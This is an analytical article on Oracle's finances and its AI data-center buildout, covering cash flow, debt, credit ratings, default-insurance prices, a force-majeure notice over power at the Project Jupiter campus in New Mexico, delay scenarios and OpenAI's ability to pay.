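Oracle spent $28.5 billion on capital expenditure in the quarter that ended on 31 August, up from $8.5 billion a year earlier, Wheatley noted. Its operations brought in $23.1 billion of cash, which left free cash flow of minus $5.4 billion. A year earlier, operating cash flow of about $8.1 billion nearly covered capital expenditure.

Even the $23.1 billion makes Oracle's position look better than it is. EconoTimes reported that $11.4 billion of it came from customers who had paid so far in advance that the accounts treat the payments partly as loans. Without that money, free cash flow would have been about minus $16.8 billion. The prepayments reduce what Oracle has to borrow, but Oracle still has to supply the computing, and it won't collect the same money again when it does.

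Oracle's free cash flow was minus $23.7 billion in fiscal 2026, which ended in May. For the 12 months to August, the rating agency Moody's put it at minus $35 billion, according to Eastmoney's *穆迪确认甲骨文“Baa2”高级无担保债务评级 维持负面展望* (2026), while Oracle's own figures give about minus $29 billion. Dividends explain the difference, because Moody's usually subtracts them and Oracle pays almost $6 billion a year.

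Oracle has filled the gap by selling shares and borrowing. It sold $20 billion of stock during the quarter and raised another $20 billion on expensive terms in early November, half from shares and half from notes. EconoTimes' *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes* (2026) reported that the new shares sold for 11.2% less than the last closing price before the sale, and that the notes pay between 7% and 8.65% a year. Interest on the $10 billion of notes will cost Oracle at least $700 million a year, more than 11 times what it would save if full rent at Project Jupiter started a year late.

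Oracle had $125.3 billion in notes and other borrowings at the end of August, and the November notes bring the total to about $135 billion. It has also committed $288 billion to leases, nearly all for data centers, that have not begun and don't yet appear on its balance sheet. These commitments were about $100 billion in August 2025 and $248 billion three months later, according to CreditSights' *Oracle Lease Commits*. They presumably include Project Jupiter, since its buildings are unfinished.

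The length of these leases adds to the risk. A filing quoted by TechRadar gave terms of 15 to 19 years for the leases outstanding in November 2025, while OpenAI's contract runs for about five. Oracle will have to renew with OpenAI or find other customers to cover most of the lease period. If a lease started on schedule but the power came a year late, Oracle would lose one of the years OpenAI had agreed to buy, unless OpenAI's term also started late.

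S&P cut Oracle's rating on 9 July from BBB to BBB-, the lowest investment grade, but gave it a stable outlook, according to Bolsamania's *S&P deja a Oracle a un solo escalón del bono basura* (2026). A stable outlook means S&P does not currently expect to change the rating again. Its reasons for the cut included growing capital needs, an uncertain path to profit and heavy dependence on a few customers, according to Caixin's *标普下调甲骨文长期发行人信用评级至BBB-* (2026). Quirke's *Oracle Is One Step From Junk* (2026) reported that S&P also forecast that free cash flow would fall to about minus $42 billion in fiscal 2027, almost twice the deficit it had previously expected.

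On 2 November, Moody's affirmed Oracle's Baa2 rating, one step above S&P's, but kept a negative outlook. It estimated that Oracle's debt was more than four times its annual earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization. It also thought the full cost of Oracle's AI program, including chips and leased buildings, could exceed $500 billion. Fitch rated Oracle BBB with a stable outlook in late 2025.

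Some investors are more worried than the rating agencies. In mid-October, one quote for five-year insurance against an Oracle default was 2.95% a year, or $295,000 a year to protect $10 million of debt. Dubitsky (2026), in *AI Patient Zero*, put the price at about 3% in November, up from under 0.6% a year earlier. He argued that Oracle's debt is really 9.3 times its earnings and that its rating should be six steps lower.

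Dubitsky's emphasis on Oracle's leases and purchase contracts is fair, because Oracle has to pay for them even if its customers don't pay. But treating them like ordinary debt leaves out the revenue that the leased buildings should bring in. His comparison becomes more accurate the longer a building goes without power, because Oracle owes rent on it without earning revenue from it.

### How much revenue a three-month delay would postpone

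In November, OpenAI's contract with Oracle was still worth $300 billion over five years (Scott, 2026, *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Moves To Silence Funding Doubts*). It covers about 4.5 gigawatts of computing capacity (Briefly, *Oracle insists its $300B contract with OpenAI is on schedule*). If OpenAI paid evenly for all of that capacity over the five years, it would pay $60 billion a year, or about $13.3 billion per gigawatt.

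Oracle can't deliver all 4.5 gigawatts on the first day, though. If an average of 3 gigawatts were running over the five years, Oracle would have to earn $20 billion a year from each to reach $300 billion. The table applies both prices to a three-month delay. It assumes that Project Jupiter is part of this contract and that OpenAI pays the same price for capacity at every site.

| Capacity that opens three months late | Revenue postponed at $13.3 billion per gigawatt a year | Revenue postponed at $20 billion per gigawatt a year |
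|---|---|---|
| One of the four data centers (about 0.61 gigawatts) | $2.0 billion | $3.1 billion |
| Whole campus, using 2 gigawatts | $6.7 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Whole campus, using 2.45 gigawatts | $8.2 billion | $12.3 billion |

The middle row is the most realistic for the whole campus because some of the power plant's capacity is spare. At 2 gigawatts, Project Jupiter would account for about $133 billion of OpenAI's contract, or a fifth of Oracle's entire backlog.

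Judging by Oracle's targets, these prices seem about right. The company aims for at least $225 billion of revenue in fiscal 2030 and more than 10 gigawatts of data center capacity by May 2028. Its revenue outside cloud infrastructure is now about $48 billion a year. If that stayed flat, infrastructure would have to bring in $177 billion, or almost $18 billion per gigawatt with 10 gigawatts of capacity. The true figure is probably lower, since Oracle should have more than 10 gigawatts by fiscal 2030.

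A three-month delay would push whatever the campus was due to earn in the last three months of a fiscal year into the next one. Fiscal 2029 ends in May 2029, so the amount moved into fiscal 2030 would depend on how many of the four data centers were due to be running from that March. It would be about $6.7 billion if all four were, and about $1.7 billion if only one was.

The longer delay of one to two years that SemiAnalysis estimates would hold back $27 billion to $53 billion in revenue at the lower price. Oracle would receive that revenue later if OpenAI's five years began when each building opened, but would lose it if the contract ended on a fixed date.

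A delay could lower or raise Oracle's free cash flow, depending on whether it had already paid for the computers. If it had, most of the missing revenue would also be missing cash, since Oracle would save little besides gas and staff costs. If it postponed buying them, free cash flow could be higher during the delay, because computers for 2 gigawatts would cost about $70 billion at the illustrative price, far more than a year's revenue from them. Strong free cash flow in 2028 could therefore be a sign that Oracle was behind schedule.

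### Whether Oracle feels a delay more than its rivals

Jackson Ader, an analyst at the investment bank KeyBanc, told Barron's that investors feared the notice meant some of the revenue in Oracle's backlog would arrive later. He said Oracle had "the most tenuous of cash positions" among the largest cloud companies. He thought similar problems might spread to other companies, but that Oracle would feel them "more acutely" than rivals with more cash.

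The ratings support Ader's view. Quirke listed Microsoft at AAA, Alphabet at AA+ and Amazon at AA, all far above Oracle's BBB-. The three companies started with more money and less debt than Oracle, though they too have spent much of their cash on AI and sold bonds to pay for more. Each could pay for an idle data center out of a large existing business, while Oracle has to keep paying with money it raised for construction.

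Oracle first responded that the campus was on schedule. It responded more fully at an investor day on 28 October, when chief financial officer Hilary Maxson forecast positive free cash flow late in fiscal 2028 and $30 billion in fiscal 2029. Analysts had expected negative free cash flow that year, according to *Oracle shares jump as it targets $30B in free cash flow* (Dina, 2026). Oracle also promised to raise no more than $20 billion from new shares and debt through May 2030. It said that prepayments, customer-supplied hardware and vendor financing, in which suppliers let it pay later, would reduce the cash it needs upfront.

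The company raised the full $20 billion five days later. On 20 November, Oracle announced it had "secured all the funding we need to fulfill our contract with OpenAI". It described the Abilene campus as nearly complete and the Shackelford County campus as fully permitted, but did not mention Project Jupiter.

This is a good answer to the fear that Oracle will run out of money in the next year, but it is less convincing about 2028 and 2029. A late campus should not prevent Oracle from reaching positive cash flow by May 2028, since Project Jupiter would have earned little by then even on schedule. The $30 billion for fiscal 2029 is more exposed to a delay, because by then Oracle may have bought many of the computers and be counting on OpenAI's payments for them.

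Oracle's promise to stop raising money also leaves it less room to absorb a delay. The $20 billion limit does not apply to refinancing old debt (EconoTimes, *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract*, 2026), but Oracle has already raised the full amount. If a delay at this one campus left it short of money, Oracle would have to get more from suppliers and customers, slow down other construction or break its promise, a choice Microsoft would not face.

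### What OpenAI could do, and whether it can pay

Oracle and OpenAI have not published their contract, so OpenAI's options if capacity comes late are not publicly known. Large computing contracts often give the customer a credit or a lower price for late delivery, and sometimes let the customer cancel the late part after a final deadline. OpenAI might also accept capacity at another site. Cancellation would be the worst result for Oracle because it would lose the order and still owe rent to Blue Owl.

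Oracle denied earlier reports of delays to OpenAI's data centers. In a statement that Briefly carried, it said the two companies had agreed on sites and delivery dates together, and that there were no delays "to any sites required to meet our contractual commitments". This wording leaves open the possibility that a site runs late without breaching the contract, if Oracle has enough capacity elsewhere. Oracle plans to add 7 gigawatts in the next couple of years, so it may have some room to move OpenAI's work between sites. But replacing 2 gigawatts would be difficult, because Oracle has promised much of its other capacity to other customers or to OpenAI itself.

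OpenAI may not want to penalize Oracle for a delay because, although it needs the computing capacity, a late campus also postpones its bills. Its contract with Oracle averages $60 billion a year, and it has made other commitments of similar size. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI accounted for 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog, or about $280 billion.

Oracle depends heavily on OpenAI being able to pay all this. In July, S&P attributed about half of Oracle's backlog to OpenAI, and in November Dubitsky put the share at about 45%. The share has probably fallen because Oracle has signed other customers. Moody's cited the dependence on OpenAI as one reason for its negative outlook. Quirke pointed out that Oracle would still owe everything it has promised for buildings and equipment if OpenAI's payments slowed.

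A delay might leave Oracle better off if OpenAI ran short of money. Oracle would still owe the rent, but it might not yet have spent tens of billions of dollars on computers for the site. If it had already bought them, it would need to find new customers to use them. That looks easy at present, because nearly all of Oracle's chips are in use and prices are rising on renewal. It would be much harder if OpenAI, the largest buyer of computing capacity, had just stopped paying, because Microsoft and OpenAI's other suppliers would be trying to fill empty data centers at the same time.

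## What the notice says about investing in AI data centers

Investors in AI data centers assume that demand for computing will last, sites will be ready on time, tenants will pay as contracted, and lenders will keep funding construction. Oracle's notice is good evidence that a lack of power can delay a site. It is weak evidence about whether tenants will pay or lenders will keep funding construction, and almost no evidence about demand.

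### How investors reacted

Oracle's shares fell more than 3% in regular trading on 24 September, Wheatley reported. Reuters, in a story carried by BNN Bloomberg, put the fall at around 4% that afternoon. Oracle has roughly three billion shares, trading at about $138 that day, so a 4% fall took about $17 billion off its market value.

Bloom's shares dropped too, according to the headline of a German market report, *Strom-Stress für KI*. The stock was still up more than 181% since January when it closed at $277.58 on 1 October, according to Foreign Policy Journal's *Bloom Energy (NYSE: BE) CEO Dismisses Oracle Force Majeure Fears* (2026). Duprey reported that Blue Owl's shares had fallen 46% over the previous 12 months and connected the fall with the campus's troubles. But those 12 months ended just as the notice became public, so the figure can't measure the reaction to it.

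Peck reported the next day that Oracle's bonds due in 2055 were trading at 77 cents on the dollar. Part of that discount comes from a general rise in interest rates, because old bonds lose value when new ones pay more. The yield on ten-year US government debt reached 5.33% around the start of October, its highest since 2002.

The price of insurance against an Oracle default is a better guide, because general interest rates barely affect it. It rose on the day of the notice and kept rising:

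- In early October it reached a record 2.61% of the insured debt per year, according to 杨, in *甲骨文CDS利差创历史新高*.
- By mid-October it was 2.88%, according to Westbrook (2026), in *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles*.
- At the end of November it was 3.71%, according to 中财网's *Oracle AI烧钱债务危机警报 CDS飙至历史高位* (2026).
- On 4 December it reached 3.85%, according to BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*.

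杨 put the implied chance of a default within five years at more than 20%, based on the early October price. That overstates the real risk because sellers of the insurance charge extra for bearing risk, and the calculation counts that extra charge as expected losses. Historically, only a few percent of companies with Oracle's S&P rating have defaulted within five years. The steady rise in the price is more informative than its level, and it happened while Oracle kept its investment-grade rating.

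The shares also kept falling. They were down 30% for the year when Peck wrote and 47% by the end of November, a further loss of about a quarter of their value. The notice can't explain all of that drop, because in the same weeks Oracle sold new shares at a discount and investors turned against other companies that had borrowed heavily for AI.

### How much one day's fall can prove

A modest fall in Oracle's shares on 24 September doesn't mean investors thought a delay would be harmless, because a share price reacts only to what investors didn't already know. They had known since August that the pipeline was late, and the shares had fallen 3.7% on that news. Banks were also quoting the campus's loan at around 90 cents on the dollar before the notice came out.

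The $17 billion fall in Oracle's value doesn't mean investors had worked out what a delay would cost. It was about 11 times the roughly $1.5 billion Oracle would pay in interest and rent during a year's wait. Investors may have feared a much longer delay, or trouble at Oracle's other sites. The fall may also have been normal for a volatile stock. If Oracle's shares had an annual volatility of 60%, which is plausible for 2026, a typical daily move would be nearly 4%.

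Earlier falls on data center news show how unreliable a first reaction can be.

| News | Shares | One-day fall | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Owl stays out of Oracle's Michigan campus (December 2025) | Oracle | 5.4% | Oracle's bond sale in February drew record demand |
| Oracle and OpenAI drop an expansion at Abilene (March 2026) | Bloom | 15.5% | Microsoft took the neighboring site |
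| Crusoe reportedly pauses a Wyoming campus (June 2026) | Bloom | Over 10% | The local utility denied that the project had paused |
| Oracle's notice (September 2026) | Oracle | 3% to 4% | The shares fell by about another quarter in two months |
| OpenAI reportedly misses its revenue goal (December 2026) | Oracle | 7.8% | Too recent to judge |

The clearest warning is the Wyoming case, in which Bloom Energy's stock fell more than 10% over a report that the utility disputed. SentiSense's *Bloom Energy Stock Experiences Turbulence Amid Project Pause and P/E Ratio Concerns* (2026) reported that the developer Crusoe had paused a 1.8-gigawatt campus in Cheyenne at a client's request. Bloom was due to supply about half of the campus's power. But according to AllMind's *Why Bloom Energy Stock Plunged Over 10% Today*, the utility, Black Hills, said that nobody had paused the project and that it still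 expected a start by early 2028.

Oracle's shares fell about twice as much after the report about OpenAI's revenue in December as they did after the notice. Investors seem to worry more about whether Oracle's largest customer can pay than about whether one campus opens late.

### Whether demand for computing will last

Oracle blamed the power supply, and its behavior makes it unlikely that weak demand was the real reason. It has considered trucking gas to the site at four times the normal cost and proposed a grid connection that put it at odds with the county. Oracle would have had little reason to do either if it had ordered more computing than it could sell and wanted a delay.

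Bloom's chief executive, KR Sridhar, told Bloomberg TV that Bloom could redirect fuel cells to another site even when they were already on trucks, Foreign Policy Journal reported, and he kept his forecasts for 2026 and 2027. Redirecting the cells helps only if demand is strong and other customers have sites ready, with gas and permits. Sridhar also has an interest in reassuring shareholders.

Bloom also depends heavily on one buyer. Before the notice, Nevokshonoff estimated in *Cracks in the Pipe* that Oracle accounted for nearly 70% of the orders for which Bloom had named the customer. Bloom can send Oracle's cells to a different Oracle campus, but it would struggle to replace Oracle if Oracle slowed construction everywhere.

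Abilene, Texas, offers better evidence because buyers made actual choices there. OpenAI had planned to expand its campus to 2.1 gigawatts but decided to put that capacity elsewhere, according to *OpenAI Stargate*, a review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI data centers. Microsoft then partnered with Crusoe on the 900-megawatt site next door, which shows that there was still demand for data centers in Abilene. Parameter's *Bloom Energy BE stock plunges 15 as Oracle OpenAI Texas data center* (2026) described OpenAI's decision as a cancellation, and Bloom Energy's investors reacted as if the demand had disappeared.

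The worst news about demand came on 4 December, when BriefTea, summarizing Reuters, reported that OpenAI had missed its fourth-quarter revenue goal by nearly 20%. OpenAI's revenue may still be growing fast, but the company can afford its Oracle contract, which averages $60 billion a year, only if it keeps growing quickly or raises much more money.

Expectations have changed since October 2025, when Bank of America analyst Brad Sills wrote that the main question was how quickly Oracle could supply enough data centers. In Fortune's *Oracle declines on concerns about fulfilling AI cloud demand* (2025), Sills named land, buildings, energy and chips as the constraints. Demand looked certain then and still looks strong in late 2026, but investors in a building with a 15-year lease need it to last well beyond OpenAI's five-year contract. A year of full data centers isn't enough to show that it will.

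### Whether sites will be ready on time

Project Jupiter had neither an air permit nor a pipeline when Oracle sent the notice, so the threat to its schedule was real. The fuel cells were not the obstacle. Nevokshonoff noted that Bloom promises power in as little as 55 days in some cases. Even with equipment delivered that quickly, a campus can go without power for years if it lacks fuel or a permit.

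However, investors should have expected at least one of Oracle's campuses to be late. By the count Semafor cited, 26% of data centers planned for 2025 ran late. If a company is building five campuses, each with that chance of being late, and the delays are independent, there is a 78% chance that at least one runs late and a 39% chance that two or more do. Gigawatt campuses are probably riskier than the average project in that sample, since few companies have built one before.

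Oracle's denials deserve little weight. Bloomberg had reported earlier that Oracle was moving the completion of some data centers for OpenAI from 2027 to 2028 (Ashraf, *Oracle Denies Data Center Delay Report After Shares Slide*). Oracle told Reuters that no site was delayed, but by October 2026 Morgan Stanley was warning of the same kind of delay at Oracle's Wisconsin campus.

The International Energy Agency found the same problem in several countries. Its November outlook, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), projected that data centers would double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030. But it found that slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging limit that growth. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what local grids can support,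 and the agency expects developers won't build them all.

Project Jupiter's microgrid was meant to avoid the wait for a grid connection, but its developers had to wait for a pipeline and an air permit. Other developers have tried different ways to avoid waiting for the grid. Crusoe faced a seven-year wait for power equipment and bought turbines derived from aircraft engines, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. The wait for those turbines grew as other companies bought them too. The developer Vantage ordered more than 670 piston engines for its campus in Shackelford County, Texas.

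Cleanview also found that OpenAI's sites are slower and more expensive than its competitors'. If so, the trouble in New Mexico may stem more from Stargate's need for enormous sites quickly than from problems common to AI data centers. Investors in a smaller building with a working grid connection can learn little from it.

Local consent is becoming harder to get. On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents in Harwood and elsewhere objected to utility bills, water use and air pollution.

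The results probably exaggerate how hostile the average town is, because residents mostly put such measures on the ballot where a project has already angered them. They also don't describe what happened in New Mexico, where the county approved the tax relief but a state official and environmental groups slowed the campus. A developer can win over local politicians and still lack the consent of others who can block the project.

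### Three other Oracle campuses

Delays and changes at three other Oracle sites had different causes, and the cost fell on different companies.

| Campus | What went wrong | Length of delay | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Regulators restarted their review of a power line | About six months to a year | Oracle posts collateral, and its landlord may wait for rent |
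| Saline Township, Michigan | Blue Owl declined to invest | None reported | Unclear, but Oracle needed money from elsewhere |
| Abilene expansion, Texas | OpenAI moved the capacity to other sites | OpenAI dropped it | Crusoe, until it found Microsoft |

The Wisconsin campus is the closest comparison with New Mexico. Oracle leases it from Vantage, and its four buildings are designed for about 902 megawatts of computers. According to 杨, construction is going well, but the campus needs new transmission lines that the state's Public Service Commission has to approve. In August, the commission withdrew its finding that the transmission company's application was complete, so the company had to apply again. Morgan Stanley saw a material risk that significant power would not arrive until mid-2028. In June, Oracle had expected the first delivery in the second half of 2027.

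A campus that relies on the grid and one that avoids it both lack power, and in both cases a public authority delayed the connection. But Oracle may be better protected in Wisconsin. Morgan Stanley expects Oracle to start paying rent on all four buildings there at about the time the power arrives, which suggests that Vantage could go without full rent until then. At Project Jupiter, Oracle already pays the lower development-stage rent and the interest on the loan.

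With the Wisconsin project delayed, Oracle is putting up collateral for electricity it may not receive until 2028. The local utility's parent company required more collateral after S&P cut Oracle's credit rating in July.

Blue Owl had been expected to arrange about $10 billion for the one-gigawatt Michigan campus but left over a disagreement about the loan terms, according to TechCentral.ie's *Oracle shares fall after key investor pulls out* (2025). W.Media's *Oracle scrambles to calm nerves after stocks fall* (2025) also cited tighter lending, Oracle's growing debt and the risk of construction delays. These accounts are compatible, since a lender worried about debt and delays will ask for tougher terms.

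Blue Owl had already invested $3 billion in the New Mexico project when it declined to fund the Michigan one, nine months before the notice. The refusal suggests it had become more cautious about Oracle, though it may already have had as much money in Oracle's projects as it wanted.

### How much computing a delay would postpone

The campus has no working computers yet. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* estimates that at the end of 2028 it will have computing power equal to 5.1 million H100s, a 2022 Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit for comparing data centers. Epoch puts the power available to the computers at 1,750 megawatts and the capital cost at $66.3 billion.

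Oracle and OpenAI's campus in Abilene already runs the equivalent of about one million H100s on 824 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. Project Jupiter would have about five times as much computing power but use only about twice as much electricity. Epoch must therefore expect the chips in New Mexico to do about 2.4 times as much work per megawatt as Abilene's. If they were only as efficient as Abilene's, Project Jupiter would have the equivalent of about 2.2 million H100s.

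The table shows how much computing a delay to the whole campus would postpone. One H100-year is the work one H100 could do in a year.

| Delay | Computing postponed, on Epoch's estimate | How long Abilene would need to do the same work | Computing postponed if the chips were like Abilene's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 1.3 million H100-years | 15 months | 0.5 million H100-years |
| One year | 5.1 million H100-years | 5 years | 2.2 million H100-years |
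| Two years | 10.2 million H100-years | 10 years | 4.3 million H100-years |

This would be a serious loss for OpenAI. The company is also counting on the Shackelford County campus, which Epoch expects to hold the equivalent of 4.2 million H100s by late 2028. Project Jupiter accounts for more than half of the two sites' combined expected computing power.

A delay would matter much less to the world's supply of computing. Chipmakers had delivered the equivalent of roughly 15 million H100s worldwide when Epoch AI launched its database of large data centers, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Project Jupiter would have been a third of that. But if the total doubles three times by the end of 2028, it will reach 120 million, and the campus will hold about 4% of it. Oracle could also send chips meant for New Mexico to other sites with spare power, so the loss would be smaller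 than the table suggests.

Epoch's date is a rough guess. A stormwater permit gave the end of 2027 as the completion date for that work, and Epoch added a year because of the state of the site. Satellite pictures from June showed structural work on the main buildings but no completed roofs. Epoch last updated the estimate on 31 July, two weeks before Transwestern postponed the pipeline, so it does not reflect that delay.

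### Whether tenants will pay as contracted

No one has reported Oracle missing a rent payment at Project Jupiter, but its notice shows that even a tenant with a very strict lease will look for ways to pay less, as landlords should expect. Johnathan Owen, who manages bonds at TwentyFour Asset Management, told Peck that a tenant wouldn't want to make lease payments "on a project that doesn't currently exist".

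Oracle's ability to pay full rent in 2030 depends largely on its customers, so investors can't judge it from the notice. Even a strict lease doesn't protect the banks if OpenAI runs out of money and Oracle can't replace the revenue. OpenAI's missed revenue goal is therefore worse news for the banks than the notice was.

Investors consider some tenants much more likely to default than others. Westbrook reported that in mid-October, insurance against a default by CoreWeave, a loss-making company that rents out AI computing, cost more than 10% a year. CoreWeave owed nearly $50 billion, and its shares fell by about a fifth between the start of trading on 14 October and that evening. Insurance against defaults by Amazon, Alphabet and Meta also reached record prices but stayed far cheaper than Oracle's.

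A landlord with Amazon as its tenant therefore faces a very different risk from Blue Owl's. Investors in a data center fund should find out which tenants pay the rent, because the buildings may look much the same.

### Whether lenders will keep funding construction

Lenders had doubts about Oracle long before the notice but have kept lending to it. Bloomberg's *Oracle-Blue Owl Decoupling Rattles Markets Ahead of Debt Deluge* (2025) reported in December that even a slight hint of trouble at a data center was enough to frighten investors. Oracle's debt then traded like junk bonds for weeks. In February, the company's $25 billion bond sale drew record demand, and it announced that it would also raise about $25 billion from equity, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle $25 Billion Bond Sale Helps Ease Fears of AI Debt Wave* (2026).

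Oracle could still borrow in November, after the notice, but had to pay up to 8.65% a year. By 4 December the yield on its bonds due in 2031 had reached 8.47%. Borrowing has become expensive enough to affect which projects make sense. At Project Jupiter, Blue Owl expects to earn about 11% a year on its equity after completion. That is not much more than the yield on Oracle's ordinary bonds, given the risk of owning an unfinished campus.

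The next big test is refinancing Abilene's $9.4 billion construction loan, which falls due in 2028. The borrower has been paying only interest, so it will need new long-term debt to repay the full amount. Each percentage point of interest on that debt will cost $94 million a year. Morgan Stanley argued, in the report that 杨 described, that late projects make it harder to refinance finished ones because investors judge all these projects' debt by Oracle's credit. Abilene could therefore pay a higher interest rate because of permits in New Mexico and Wisconsin, even though six of its eight buildings are complete.

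Those two late campuses account for about $33 billion of the roughly $79 billion in construction debt tied to Oracle, or about 40%. This is one of the best reasons to take the notice seriously, because although it concerns only one site, the lenders behind that $33 billion are waiting for power at one campus or the other.

The Bank of England warned in late November that borrowing for AI was adding to the risks in the global financial system, Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds during the year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said this made stress in one area more likely to spread.

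Project Jupiter's unpublished lease is an example of how opaque these deals can be. Investors in other Oracle-linked debt reacted to the notice without knowing whether their own contracts had similar terms. That uncertainty probably caused some of the brief jump in borrowing costs on that debt that day.

### Three readings of the notice

Some commentators saw the notice as an early sign that construction of AI data centers is stalling. Rao wrote that it added to fears about the buildout. Duprey warned that if the campus's problems spread, Oracle's order backlog "becomes theoretical". Dubitsky had already suggested in December 2025 that Oracle could be "patient zero" if an AI bubble burst.

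The facts so far don't point to a stall. Work at Project Jupiter continued in October, and Oracle raised more money in November to keep building. The International Energy Agency expects data centers to use far more electricity by 2030, even with the limits it describes. The pessimists have a stronger case about Oracle's finances than about construction, and insurance against an Oracle default has become more expensive since September.

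Lindsay Tyler, a credit analyst at Morgan Stanley, made a more careful pessimistic case, arguing that a delay squeezes Oracle's spending into a shorter period without reducing the total. If the Wisconsin and New Mexico campuses both got power in 2028, Oracle would have to fill them with computers at nearly the same time. At an illustrative $35 billion per gigawatt, the computers would cost about $93 billion, more than three times what Oracle spent on all capital projects in the quarter to August. Customers could cover part of this by prepaying or supplying their own chips, but Tyler warned that delays might make them less willing to do so.

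Oracle described the notice as routine. According to 杨, Barclays likewise called it "credit neutral" for lenders, reasoning that a delay would let Oracle buy chips later and so ease its finances for a while. Tyler's argument is a good answer to this, because the relief is real in 2027 but could reverse in 2028, when the Abilene loan falls due.

Sending the notice may have been routine, since a careful tenant might send one even if it expected to open on time. But without the permit and pipeline, the data center was much more likely to open late than an ordinary project.

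Project Jupiter best fits the view that electricity and public consent now limit construction more than demand does. Nevokshonoff wrote before the notice that "execution, not demand" was the real risk for Bloom and that the campus was the first place it showed. The delay in Wisconsin, the energy agency's findings and Microsoft's decision to take the site next to Abilene also support this view. The ballot results are consistent with it too, since voters would have little reason to restrict data centers if nobody wanted to build them.

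But it leaves out money. The Michigan campus lost its main investor over loan terms, and investors have become steadily more reluctant to hold Oracle's debt. Roytburg (2025) wrote in December 2025 that Oracle's collapsing stock showed the AI boom was running into two hard limits, physics and debt markets. A year later, that still describes Oracle's position better than an account based on power alone.

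The limits also affect each other. A campus that waits a year for power earns nothing that year, which makes lenders more cautious about the next one. Higher interest rates then make it harder for a developer to pay for the backup power, spare equipment or more expensive sites that would reduce the risk of delay. If OpenAI's revenue keeps falling short, by 2028 Oracle could have power at Project Jupiter but no customer able to pay for all of it.
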